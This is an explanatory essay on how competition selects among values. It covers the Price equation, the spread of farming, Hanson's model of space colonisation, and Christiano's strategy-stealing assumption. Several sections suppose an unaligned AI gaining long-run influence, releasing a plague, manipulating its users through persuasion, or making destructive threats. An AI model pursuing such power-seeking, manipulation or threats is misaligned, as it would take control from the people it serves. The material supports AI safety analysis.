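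Δs_v = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance is positive if owners who love feasts tend to gain share, and negative if they tend to lose share. The other term is the average change in values from owners to heirs, with wealthier heirs counting for more. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the covariance *selection* and the other term *transmission*.

The proof is to subtract the old average of z, Σq_i z_i, from the new one, Σq_i w_i(z_i + Δz_i). Shares always add up to one, so the average of w is 1, and Σq_i w_i z_i − Σq_i z_i is therefore the covariance of w and z. The remaining part, Σq_i w_i Δz_i, is the transmission term.

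If nobody's values change, the transmission term is zero and a type's share changes by exactly the covariance. *The Price equation program* (2018) also derives this result. In the savers' first year, the change is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.01/1.0201, or about a hundredth of a percentage point, which matches the growth formula.

The same change in share can happen in very different ways. In each row of the table, people who love feasts own 50 percent of all wealth at the start of a generation and 40 percent at the end. The effects are in percentage points.

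| What happens to people who love feasts | Selection | Transmission |
|---|---|---|
| They lose a fifth of their share, and all their heirs love feasts | −10 | 0 |
| Their share holds steady, but a fifth of it goes to heirs who don't care for feasts | 0 | −10 |
| Their share grows by a fifth, but a third of it goes to heirs who don't care for feasts | +10 | −20 |

A historian who knew only that the share had fallen from 50 to 40 percent could not tell which of these had happened. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, made the same point by simulating 1,000 singers over 20 generations, each of whom learned from five singers in the previous generation. In one run, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In another, pupils picked their teachers at random but forgot details and replaced them with something more predictable. In the third,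 pupils preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. Song complexity fell along almost the same curve in all three runs.

Biologists rarely have this problem because cells copy DNA faithfully whatever it contains, so the transmission term usually drops out. But Nettle points out that people reconstruct what they learn, and their lapses and purposes shape the result. Values are probably more like songs than genes in this respect. A steady drift in one direction is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that competition has selected a society's values.

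Members of the Quiverfull movement have large families, but many of their children leave the faith, so selection and transmission change the movement's share in opposite directions. On the movement's own figures, selection adds about 5.5 percentage points to a starting share of 2 percent in one generation, while transmission subtracts about 6, leaving a share of 1.5 percent.

Something similar seems to have happened with education. Bostrom cites a finding that women with a university education had 35 percent lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. If daughters had the same level of education as their mothers, university-educated women would be getting rarer. Instead, universities have expanded by taking in daughters of women who never went.

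Some biologists consider the equation empty. Van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's stock answer that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. He grants that the equation predicts nothing, because next year's covariance may differ from this year's, but values it as a general definition of selection.

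A negative covariance between love of feasts and growth does not prove that loving feasts reduced growth, because an earthquake may happen to hit the people who love feasts. Gardner removes this kind of chance by replacing each owner's actual growth with the average over all possible outcomes. But people who love feasts may also live on a flood plain, which lowers their expected growth for reasons unrelated to what their values lead them to do. To establish selection on values, one also has to show how the value affects growth.

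The division between selection and transmission depends partly on how the change is calculated. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) compares the standard form with an alternative that averages the changes between parents and offspring without weighting them by fitness. In the last row of the table, the alternative gives +6.7 points for selection and −16.7 for transmission. The total is still −10, but the amount attributed to selection is different from that in the standard form.

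### The channels

A group can gain influence by taking what others own or by growing faster than they do, for example by saving more or having more children. Bostrom mentions a study in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions. He contrasts them with the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters have promised to have no children. If people could get that conviction only from their parents, it would disappear within a generation.

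Conquest shifts power faster than growth does and leaves the losers poorer in absolute terms. It selects among values if some values make people more willing to attack or better at fighting together. If two armies differ only in the weather they march through, the outcome may still change which values a country's rulers hold, but the change is due to luck.

Influence also shifts when people change their minds. Supporters of human extinction and celibate religious orders can replace their members by persuading others to join. Persuasion takes time and money that a group could have invested, so a group may gain converts while falling behind in wealth. Conversion can count as selection or transmission, depending on what one tracks. If one tracks owners and their heirs, it counts as transmission. In Nettle's simulation, fitness is the number of pupils a singer influences, so a singer who attracts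 more pupils than others contributes to selection. Either way, it is selection on values if people converted because of the group's values.

People can adopt a practice by imitation without anyone promoting it. The spenders may notice their neighbours' new barns and start saving too, but they may still care about feasts, because it is easier to copy what people do than what they want. Imitation can therefore spread a practice through a whole population without changing what people value.

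A practice can also gradually turn into a value. A woman might save all her life for a great feast in her old age. Her children watch her save for forty years, admire her for it, and are grown up by the time the feast takes place. They may learn to value thrift for its own sake, though for her it was a means to the feast. The family's values would then have changed without anyone losing wealth or arguing.

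Evolution may do something similar to the desire for children. Bostrom describes present human nature as out of equilibrium, because most people do not want as many descendants as possible. They want things such as sex and children to bring up, and birth control lets them have sex without having children. He expects that if technology and society stayed as they are, people would probably evolve a direct desire for reproductive success, or perhaps an instinctive dislike of birth control. Cultural change might produce the same result sooner.

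In a blog post, *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that our values are currently a mess of habits and desires that we poorly understand. He expects that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know in the abstract that they simply want more descendants. Such a goal would help them work out what to do in unfamiliar surroundings, where inherited habits might mislead them. He finds this prediction disturbing but says he has got used to it.

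### Pressure on behaviour

Competition can force people to change what they do without changing what they want. For example, two states in an arms race spend money on weapons even though both still want to spend it on hospitals.

Competitive pressure selects among values when some values make it harder to adapt. Suppose every village has to keep a militia or be overrun. Villages that merely dislike drill form militias anyway, but pacifist villages refuse and lose their land. A generation later, all the surviving villages have militias. Most of their people may dislike drill as much as ever, but there are fewer pacifists.

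Competition also selects values only through the behaviour they produce, so two values that lead to the same actions do equally well. A saver who loves money for its own sake and one who wants to fund a great concert hall for her descendants in 500 years both reinvest everything, and their wealth grows at the same rate. People disagree about how often rivals with different values can copy a winning strategy.

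In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson warns that people's good behaviour can be a poor guide to their values. If mobs punish everyone who breaks their norms, evolution will favour people who are good at pleasing mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, evolution will favour people who are good at winning influence over that government. In both cases, he argues, people would please those in power as a way of having more descendants.

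### Farmers and foragers

The spread of agriculture is the largest historical case of competition changing how people live. In Assadi's account, farmers replaced some foragers through population growth and conquest over thousands of years, and other foragers took up farming.

Farming could outcompete foraging even though it made people sicker. Assadi bases his account of early farmers' poor health on two reviews, from 1995 and 2009. A group's growth depends on how many of its members survive and raise children, which can rise while the average person gets worse off. Suppose a valley feeds 100 foragers well. Farming produces ten times as much food, and the population grows to 1,200. Each farmer eats a sixth less than a forager did, but the farmers outnumber the foragers twelve to one. In the Price equation, w measures that growth in numbers, not how people feel.

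The evidence on replacement comes mostly from genes. If farming had spread only by imitation, the first farmers' genes need not have spread with it. Assadi relies on a 1991 study by Sokal and colleagues, and calls the competitive account "at least a plausible interpretation" of such results. Ancient DNA has since strengthened the case for replacement in much of Europe, where early farmers descended largely from Anatolian migrants who mixed somewhat with local foragers, but it does not settle what happened elsewhere.

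It is much less clear how far farming selected among values. Bones can show hunger and disease, and DNA can show ancestry, but neither shows what people cared about. Replacement would have spread the farmers' values only if they differed from the foragers' and the farmers' children kept them. Conversion could also have selected among values. Some foragers probably minded giving up a wandering life more than others. If those who minded most held out longest and lost their land, farming would have favoured people who cared less about that life, even in regions where nearly everyone converted. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how competition works in general, because prehistoric foragers left no accounts of why they refused to farm.

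### Burning the cosmic commons

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives the clearest model of competition that selects for one trait. It describes a wave of colonisation spreading outwards through space. A craft, called a "seed", lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and founds a colony. The colony grows for a while, then launches more seeds towards oases farther out.

Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before reaching it, so whoever arrives first keeps it. He also assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, and that the process has gone on for a very long time.

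Let x be the distance a seed travels and T the time between one landing and the next, including the years a colony spends growing. The lineage then advances at an average speed of x/T. If there are plenty of free oases, a colony founds on average

G = R/(C × A)

new colonies. R is what it has to spend after the fixed cost of a launching facility, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip. The front of the wave goes to the lineage that has the highest x/T while keeping G at 1 or more.

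Suppose each trip covers 10 light years and takes 20 years, and one seed in 100 survives. Patient colonists wait 50 years until they can launch 200 seeds, and two survive. Hasty colonists launch 100 seeds after 40 years, and one survives. The patient lineage doubles with every trip but needs 70 years for each, while the hasty one needs 60. After 4,200 years the hasty lineage has travelled 700 light years and the patient one 600, a distance the hasty lineage reached 600 years earlier.

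Some hasty colonists fall behind the front, and in Hanson's model these stragglers grow more numerous with each generation, so the patient colonists may arrive to find many oases taken. Most of the colonised universe eventually lies far behind the front, but if the stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences, the values that won at the front also fill much of that space.

Any lineage at the front with G above 1 could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther and pull ahead. If some colonists do so without dying out, they become the new front. In the long run G there falls to exactly 1, meaning that on average only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to found another colony. The colonists also put a lot of resources into making seeds tougher. If the risk per mile is constant and destroys all but one in a trillion ordinary seeds, one in a million seeds twice as tough will survive,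 so a million of the tougher seeds yield as many survivors as a trillion ordinary ones.

The colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore most of the rest, which may include starlight and most of a star's mass. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns most of the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

In his paper, Hanson wanted to predict how space colonists would behave, and to see whether a wave of them could have passed our part of the galaxy and left it looking empty. Carlsmith cites the paper as a standard example of a lose-lose race, in which all parties would prefer to go slower, but Hanson does not claim this or compare the colonists' welfare with what it would have been under a treaty. The colonists at the front mainly value whatever keeps them there, so they may have no wish to slow down.

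The race becomes one that everyone regrets if we add colonists who want the stars for something else. Suppose two civilisations both want to build cities that last, and each burns fuel to keep the other from reaching the best stars first. Both would prefer to divide the stars and save the fuel, so the fuel they burn only to beat each other is lose-lose waste. If some of their descendants then want nothing except to reach the next star as soon as possible, burning that fuel gets those descendants exactly what they want. They would gain at the city builders' expense, which is selection on values. The space race therefore combines both harms only if a history like this comes before the one Hanson models.

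Even colonists who want only descendants might still waste a small amount of resources in a way that leaves them all worse off. A seed that lands at an occupied oasis is lost, and Hanson finds that colonists devote more resources to finding free oases as fewer are left. A reliable register of occupied oases would probably benefit them all.

Slower colonists may still get something, because Hanson allows for later waves that live on what the first one left behind. The volume a wave covers grows with the cube of its speed, so a wave 79 percent as fast covers about half as much space in the same time. He leaves property rights and other forms of coordination for future work. Hanson (2008) later made the mix of "personalities" at the frontier, from the rapacious to the careful, depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate.

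### What selection needs

Selection needs *variation that lasts*. Gardner writes the selection term as the variance of a trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fit line relating fitness to that trait. When a value is simply present or absent, the variance is s(1 − s), where s is the share of influence its holders have. The variance is 0.0099 when the savers own 1 percent and 0.25 when they own half, which explains why they gain so slowly at first. There would be nothing to select if everyone held the same values, but a small minority with different values is enough. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload themselves, make many copies and give up leisure if that increased their fitness.

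It also needs *transmission*, because faster growth does little for a value that the next generation drops. In the savers' case, a surprisingly small loss between generations cancels the whole advantage. If about a quarter of the savers' wealth passes in every 30-year generation to heirs who prefer to spend, and no spender's child becomes a saver, the savers never get beyond their original 1 percent. If the fraction is a seventh, their share levels off just below half. Bostrom applies the same reasoning to eudaemonic agents. If some of them or their children lose their eudaemonic preferences, at least as many others must acquire them, or the eudaemonic population will shrink even if no other group grows faster.

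Finally, selection needs *enough time under conditions that favour the same values*. The savers need 471 years with an advantage of one percentage point. If their wealth grew at 2.1 percent instead of 3, they would need about 4,700 years. Assadi argues that technology has recently changed too fast for selection to finish. Institutions that suit one level of technology don't have time to spread everywhere before the next level favours different ones. He therefore thinks the great freedom of choice in the modern world is weak evidence about a future in which technology has stopped changing.

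How quickly competition shifts power between values depends on how fast the competitors can multiply. Human families take decades to raise a new generation, but Bostrom suggests that a population of uploads could double within days. If one lineage of uploads doubled every week while the others stayed the same size, it would grow from 1 percent of the population to half in less than seven weeks.

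## Can good values win by copying their rivals' strategies?

A saver who wants to pay for a concert hall in 500 years gets rich as fast as one who loves money for its own sake, because both reinvest everything. The same reasoning covers almost any goal that lies far in the future. Someone who wants to fill the galaxy with concert halls and someone who wants to fill it with paperclips both first need energy, matter, knowledge and safety. These are forms of *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power that can later serve any purpose. If every far-sighted party gathers as much flexible influence as it can and spends it only at the end, they will all behave alike for most of history. People who care mainly about the near future would still lose influence, but competition would not select between far-sighted goals such as these.

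### Ninety-nine groups and one rival

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a theorem in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In her game, several players each choose an action and then receive nonnegative shares that add up to 1. An unknown fact about the world may affect which actions do well. The game is symmetric, so a player's share depends on what everyone does and not on who the player is.

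Suppose there are 100 players. Ninety-nine are groups of humans, and the last is a rival with very different goals. If each human group independently follows the rival's strategy, symmetry gives it the same expected share as the rival. Call that share e. There are 100 such shares and they add up to 1, so

100e = 1, and e = 0.01.

The rival can expect 1 percent of the total, and the humans together can expect 99 percent. The humans don't have to understand why the strategy works, and the result holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Taylor proves more generally that if a coalition knows its rivals' strategies and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total.

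Majorities of other sizes may get less than a share proportional to their size. Suppose five people each pick red or blue. Those who pick the more popular colour pay a dollar each, and those who pick the other colour split the money. Two allies pick different colours. If the other three all pick blue, they lose $3 between them. If they split two to one, they still lose 50 cents. When the payoffs are rescaled as shares of a fixed total, the three get at most half, though they are 60 percent of the players. Two of them can copy the allies, but the third has no partner and always ends up paying a dollar for picking the more popular colour. This problem doesn't arise when 99 groups face one rival the same size as each of them, because every group can copy the rival.

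A minority has no useful guarantee. Taylor describes a game in which players each pick a number and only those who match the majority's choice get anything. If there are 1,000 numbers and a majority secretly agrees on one at random, an outsider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing the prize. The theorem is therefore reassuring for people with good values only if they start with most of the power.

We can divide 1 by 100 because the total is fixed. Suppose instead that the rival's strategy destroys half of everything and all the human groups copy it. Each group still ends up with a hundredth, but of a much smaller total. Copying protects a group's share, but a group that cares about the amount it ends up with may do better by not copying and letting its share fall.

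The symmetry depends on both sides being equally capable. If the rival were better at investing, it could start with 1 percent of all wealth and still overtake the humans, just as the savers overtook the spenders.

Taylor also notes that the actions in her model don't depend on circumstances, while in the real world the best way to gain resources depends on factors such as location. A group in the desert can't copy a rival's fishing fleet, so it has to copy the method that led the rival to choose fishing. Taylor leaves open how to do that.

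### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, asked whether the real world is enough like Taylor's game for her result to hold there. The rival he considers is an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. The influence has to be flexible because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

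The name "strategy stealing" comes from the theory of board games. In some symmetric games an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a guaranteed winning strategy. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. In Christiano's version, humans would use whatever procedure the AI used to find its strategy, rather than watch the AI and repeat its moves. Wei Dai, who raised many objections in the comments, suggested that "strategy matching" would be a clearer name.

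Christiano argues that the long-run future depends on what is physically achievable and on how much influence each set of preferences has. What is achievable depends mostly on distant stars, which we can't yet affect. Our decisions could help us reach them decades sooner, but that matters little when astronomical events take billions of years. Unless we cause our own extinction, then, what we decide today mainly affects the balance of influence between preferences. Much of that influence comes from resources, and an aligned AI can easily gather them the same way an unaligned one does, then use them for different ends.

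Other strategies are harder to copy. Cooperating mostly with people who share one's values works better when there are many of them, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament's obscure rules may allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and have no equivalent for another. Christiano admits he has no clean argument for the assumption, but he treats it as a plausible default and looks for ways it could fail.

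Readers were less confident. Twenty-three of them estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to the truth to act on, and their answers ranged from 5 to 75 percent, with a median of 28. The respondents were self-selected, so the poll is weak evidence about whether the assumption is true.

### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures. In a comment, Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them by which part of the argument they undermine.

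| What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|
| Some goals make influence easier to gain | AI systems and institutions may be easier to build for goals that are easy to check, allies may unite more easily around simple goals, and some values may be easier to argue for |
| The total isn't fixed | A rival may threaten to destroy things, or take risks that endanger everyone |
| People want more than future influence | They want to stay alive, talk to others without being manipulated, and enjoy the present |

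Christiano thinks the alignment problem is the most important reason that copying rivals' strategies could fail. If anyone can build a very capable AI but every such AI ends up wanting paperclips, then building one is an excellent strategy for people who want paperclips but a useless one for everyone else.

Institutions could cause the same problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue something measurable, such as quarterly sales, societies may drift towards measurable goals. Christiano is less worried about this because he thinks institutions are still much weaker than the people in them. A company with 10,000 employees may be more capable than any one of them, but it pays out most of its gains in wages and dividends.

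Christiano calls *value drift between generations* the most obvious way the assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century nobleman with specific wishes for the distant future had no reliable way to make his great-grandchildren share them. A nobleman who trusted later generations to be wiser only had to make sure that civilisation did nothing rash. Christiano leans towards the second view. Our own values came from many generations that each gave way to the next, and he feels some duty to do the same for those who follow. He also thinks machines could be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to a new generation optional. Genetic engineering worries him more, because it might change what people want in stranger ways.

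Rivals can exploit *human fragility*. An AI that wants only paperclips could release a plague that leaves its own factories untouched. To survive such an attack, humans might have to keep some people in cold storage, which Christiano thinks would work, though most people would hate it. The paperclip AI may also be vulnerable, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure. A rival can also use *persuasion* against an AI that serves "whatever this person wants", by changing the person's mind.

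*Threats* are hard to copy even when both sides can destroy everything. Suppose the humans hold 99 units, and a rival holding 1 unit threatens to destroy everything unless it gets 10 more. The humans could make the same threat, but theirs would be less believable because they would lose 99 units by carrying it out, while the rival would lose only 1. The rival's threat might still fail, since carrying it out would leave the rival with nothing too.

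*Recklessness* favours small parties for a similar reason. Suppose a shortcut gives whoever takes it 0.05 percent of all resources but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying everything. A party with 1 percent of all resources loses 0.001 percent on average and gains 0.05, so it takes the shortcut. A party with 99 percent loses 0.099 percent on average for the same gain, so it should refuse. Christiano didn't think this was a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction deliberately than by accident. Dai replied that some people might try to cause it, for instance to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage.

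The last failure, *caring about the present*, again involves people who spend resources now instead of saving them. Christiano's rough answer is to count only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. An AI that cares more about the long term gains a one-time advantage, after which copying works as before.

Christiano's answer depends on the rival gaining its advantage only once. If the 99 groups gave half of their wealth to the present and reinvested the rest for ever, the rival's share would rise from 1 to about 2 percent and stop there. If instead they spent a third of their returns every year, as the spenders do, the rival would have half of all the wealth after 471 years. The answer therefore works for people who can set money aside and leave it alone, but not if each generation decides again how much to spend.

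### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought even a one-time advantage might be too much to concede. After enough reflection, people might conclude that they should have cared far more about the long term. By their own considered values, they would then have lost much of what the universe could have offered. Christiano said he worried about this, especially about people handing their resources to some AI that seemed like a good idea at the time.

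He also argued that gathering influence effectively conflicts with keeping humans in charge. Christiano wants an AI to respect what its users want from it in the short term, including their wish to stay in control. But if the AI does only what its users can understand, it can't use strategies too subtle for them. Christiano answered that he had in mind broader instructions than "start a car company", something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Even knowing nothing else about its users, such an AI could look for strategies that help with a wide range of long-term goals.

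Dai then asked what would happen if users didn't realize that some kind of resource was valuable. Christiano replied that if users expect other agents' resources to prove more useful, their AI serves them best by gathering the same kind. Dai countered that, in chess against a superhuman opponent, he might know that it was getting better positions, but this wouldn't help him find better moves. He could only let a machine of his own play to win, and then he would no longer be choosing the moves. Christiano's answer seems right for an AI that understands what its users would want if they knew what it knows, but Dai doubted that anyone had shown how to build such an AI while keeping its users in control.

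Another of Dai's objections applies even to a perfectly obedient AI. The most effective strategy might involve suffering, for instance if the best planning software contained large numbers of minds that suffer as they work. Humans would be reluctant to use that strategy, but an AI that valued only paperclips wouldn't mind it. A rival might add suffering on purpose to deter humane competitors from copying its strategy, though Christiano wasn't sure that was possible.

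Dai also questioned the plan to gather influence first and decide what to do with it later. Some of the most consequential decisions may have to be made early, before anyone has finished thinking. A party that put them off while it competed for resources could get the resources but lose the chance to make those decisions.

### Values that cost something to hold

Carlsmith's own list of possible failures starts with *expansionist* or "locust-like" values, which prize growth, power or resource use for their own sake. A paperclip maker wants galaxies because it can turn them into paperclips. It would burn one to reach the next a little sooner only if that meant more paperclips. An agent with expansionist values would burn the galaxy for a 1 percent gain in speed, so it can't be persuaded to join a treaty against burning galaxies.

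He then turns to moral constraints. A party that refuses to lie, cheat or steal has fewer strategies available than one that will do anything. Even a small handicap can matter. If honesty lowers a group's growth from 3 percent a year to 2.9 percent, its wealth halves relative to an unscrupulous rival's about every 714 years. In practice honesty may well make up for this loss, because people prefer to trade with those they can trust, but somebody who is honest only when it is profitable would get that benefit too.

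A strategy may also be bad in itself. Many people trust that free societies outcompete tyrannies, but Carlsmith observes that the evidence for this covers about a hundred years and only a few of the possible social arrangements. If the most competitive one involved exploitation, people who object to exploitation would have to choose between their principles and their share of influence.

He shares Christiano's concerns about vulnerable dependants and unequal persuasiveness. He also worries about agents that don't mind if their children or successors come to want something else, since they save the resources others use to prevent it. Agents that never reflect may also gain an advantage, because an agent that thought about the suffering its strategy causes might give the strategy up.

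In several of these cases, copying is possible but means doing something the copier's own values count as bad. Someone who hates suffering could use a cruel strategy for a thousand years and then devote everything it won to preventing suffering. If that prevented more suffering than the strategy caused, a *consequentialist*, who judges actions only by their results, might accept it, but someone who thinks cruelty is wrong whatever it achieves could not. Carlsmith finds it unsurprising that the strategy-stealing assumption came out of a broadly consequentialist tradition.

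### Can values come apart from competition?

If copying worked perfectly, competition would determine how much influence each party had, but not what each party wanted. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano calls this "decoupling" and treats it as a goal. Suppose Alice and Bob are rivals. They could agree to stop competing until they have worked out what they want, but then they would have to halt any economic development that might later give one of them an edge. Or they could leave the competing to AI systems that earn money, fight if necessary and keep them safe, while Alice and Bob think, argue and change their minds at their own pace.

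People have always been able to copy their rivals' strategies to some extent, by making their fortune first and deciding afterwards how to use it. But decades of competition change people, and by the time they retire they may no longer want what they were saving for. If an assistant did all the competing, its owner would avoid that change.

Digital minds might also preserve their goals more reliably than people do. Living things make copying errors in every generation, but a computer can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any that differ, which makes accidental change very unlikely. If an AI also kept its goals in a separate part of its program, it could redesign everything else without changing them.

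Sceptics reply that agents grow more capable by building successors, and that checking a successor's values takes time. Current AI systems don't store their goals in a separate part, so leaving one component unchanged would not guarantee that a redesigned system still pursued the same goals.

Suppose a careful lineage of AI systems doubles every 12 months because it tests each new version, and a careless one doubles every 10. Starting from one system each, after ten years the careful lineage has 1,024 members and the careless one 4,096. If a tenth of the careless systems lose the original goals at each doubling, about 1,157 of the 4,096 still have them, so carelessness has spread those goals slightly further than care would have. If 15 percent lose them each time, only about 583 still have them, and care would have spread the goals further.

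Competition therefore wouldn't always favour the agent that takes the most risks with its successors. But perfect fidelity wouldn't necessarily win either, and an agent that doesn't care what its successors want can count all 4,096 of them as a success. Carelessness should help most where many resources are unclaimed, because fast growth gains the most there. If some agents accept a little drift to grow faster, new values keep appearing and competition can select among them.

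Christiano himself sees several limits to decoupling. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn from each other, but each could use the conversation to manipulate the other, and both might rush to become cleverer for that reason. Waiting too long could also lose them a chance to cooperate, because they might agree to treat each other well whoever wins, but only before the winner knows who it will be.

He also finds it a little frightening that competition would no longer penalise mistakes. Today, a community that reasons foolishly tends to lose out to people with more accurate views. Under perfect decoupling, that community would keep all its resources, however foolish its conclusions about how to use them.

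In a comment on the same post, Dai went further and suggested that few people may know how to think well without competitive pressure. He proposed that our standards for evidence and argument came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because Europeans conquered other societies, or because others adopted them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Without that pressure, the standards might decay or drift. This history is contestable, but if he is even partly right, shielding people's values from competition could make people worse at reflecting on them.

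### Two fleets

Space is where small competitive differences might matter most, because the distances are so great. Suppose two fleets leave at the same time for a galaxy a billion light years away, one at 0.98 of the speed of light and the other at 0.99. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the slower fleet takes

1,000,000,000 / 0.98 ≈ 1,020.4 million years,

and the faster one takes

1,000,000,000 / 0.99 ≈ 1,010.1 million years.

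The faster fleet arrives about 10 million years earlier. That would be ample time to settle all of a galaxy the size of ours, which is roughly 100,000 light years across. If whoever arrives first keeps what it finds, a speed difference of about 1 percent decides who holds the whole galaxy.

Whether this amounts to selection on values depends on why one fleet is faster. A ship that can found a colony already carries vast amounts of technical information, so a few more instructions to build happy cities at the end would add very little weight and hardly slow it. If they slowed it by a trillionth, it would arrive about nine hours late after a billion-year trip, and a bit of dust on the way could delay it more.

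A speed difference as large as the one between the two fleets would more likely come from how much their owners were willing to burn. Each kilogram moving at 0.99 of light speed has about 51 percent more kinetic energy than at 0.98, and the fleet has to brake on arrival. Suppose 100 galaxies are at stake and the extra speed takes as much energy as the owners could get from five of them. People who want to build cities would use that energy, because they would still have 95 galaxies' worth left. If the extra speed took 120 galaxies' worth, they would refuse. A civilisation with expansionist values might go faster even then, provided it had the energy, because burning things to move faster is part of what it wants.

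Far-sighted builders can therefore copy expansionists whenever the race is worth winning. As unclaimed galaxies run out, the builders have less to gain from racing and no reason to burn the last galaxies they will ever reach. But they need the self-control to race for billions of years and then stop.

The expansion of the universe also limits how far a small advantage can grow. It carries distant galaxies away from us, so only those within a certain number of billions of light years can be reached. Over such distances, a fleet that is faster by one part in a trillion gains almost nothing over its rival. If unclaimed galaxies continued forever in every direction, the faster fleet would eventually surround its rival and take almost everything.

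### Holding a galaxy

The race matters less if a latecomer can take the galaxy from whoever got there first. Whether it can depends on *defence dominance*, a condition in which resources are far easier to hold than to seize. Carlsmith says people constantly tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, but he is sceptical of their confidence. If it doesn't, expansionist rivals could force their neighbours to devote a lot of resources to weapons, and the rivals might enjoy the arms race.

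A commenter on his talk put the chance of defence dominance at about 80 percent. Things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever holds a star can defend it with a small part of the star's output, and an attacker would have to send far more to win. On this view, leaving expansionists alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's value on average.

That figure assumes that expansionists reach very little first. When defence is easier than attack, whoever already holds a galaxy is protected, including an expansionist. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that attack is easy and expansionists take everything, and that otherwise they keep whatever they reach first. If they reach 1 percent first, the expected loss is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21 percent. If they reach half, it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent. The speed of the two fleets therefore matters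 most when defence is easier, even though that case looks safest.

When asked to explain the 80 percent, the commenter admitted that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy might be too large to dodge an attack. Defenders would then have to give up efficiency for safety, so defence would take a lot of resources after all. Chain reactions are another danger, for instance if an attacker could make stars explode.

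One reply raised *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical process in which empty space falls into a lower-energy state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40 percent chance that a sufficiently advanced civilisation could start it. Asked how this fitted with defence dominance, the commenter called it a separate problem, because vacuum decay wouldn't win anyone the resources it destroyed. That is fair as a definition, but a small party that couldn't take one star from its neighbours might still be able to threaten them all. It might carry out the threat if it could use its own resources quickly and didn't care what happened afterwards.

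These probabilities are informed guesses that depend on technology nobody has built. None of them comes from a detailed model of interstellar war.

An audience member asked Carlsmith whether the assumption might just as easily fail in favour of good values. He conceded that his case against it involves a little cheating, because the critic can choose the rival. A bad agent might have scruples of its own, or frail dependants to protect, and then it would be no better placed than a good one. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had an advantage over ours, so finding one that does proves less than it seems to. Carlsmith sees some hope in this, because the process that produces our competitors might never produce the dangerous kind. He also doubts that agents have a single ranking of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

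He is less willing to drop his worry about moral constraints, because good agents might have to be ruthless in many ways to keep up, whoever their rivals were. The danger from expansionist values depends much more on whether competition would ever produce agents who hold them.

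## Which values would unchecked competition favour?

Predictions about which values would win rest mostly on arguments about mechanisms, because nobody has observed competition over a million years. These predictions range from a universe with nobody in it to one run largely by altruists.

### Outsourcing and drudgery

Bostrom describes two ways in which evolution could go wrong while producing ever more complex and intelligent systems. He wants to challenge the confidence of people who trust evolution to keep improving things because it has produced us, and he doesn't claim that either outcome will happen.

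In the first scenario, uploads outsource their thinking to specialised modules, eventually including decisions about their private lives. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so they spread. Human-like minds might survive this if, say, a mathematics module had to fit its language module so closely that only whole minds worked well. But Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that. The human mind may be the best design only for a brain made of neurons, which nobody can copy at will or take apart and recombine.

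If the winning combinations aren't minds, they may resemble companies. A company can be very complex, but most people care about it only for what it does for human beings. Bostrom imagines a society far richer and more advanced than ours, with no beings left whose welfare matters. He wouldn't mind machines replacing biological humans, as long as the machines were conscious.

In the second scenario, the workers are conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks. Humour, love, games and art presumably helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might stop helping.

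Workers who hate this life may be unable to slow down. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, so their population could outgrow any economy until each upload earned barely enough to cover its running costs. Suppose those costs are 100 a day, and an upload that never rests earns exactly 100. One that spends a twentieth of its time on music earns 95 and, unless it has savings, goes bankrupt within days. Selection is much faster here than in the country of savers and spenders, where a love of feasts reduced people's share of wealth over centuries.

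Bostrom takes seriously the hope that competition might preserve play and perhaps even consciousness. People danced and told jokes in the Stone Age, so these habits probably had some use even when life was hard. They may have been *costly signals*, displays that are too hard to produce for anyone who lacks the quality they advertise. Only a fit peacock can sustain an extravagant tail, so peahens do well to prefer males with one. A good joke may show a quick mind in the same way. Play, and perhaps consciousness, might survive for this reason if future agents also need to prove qualities that others can't see.

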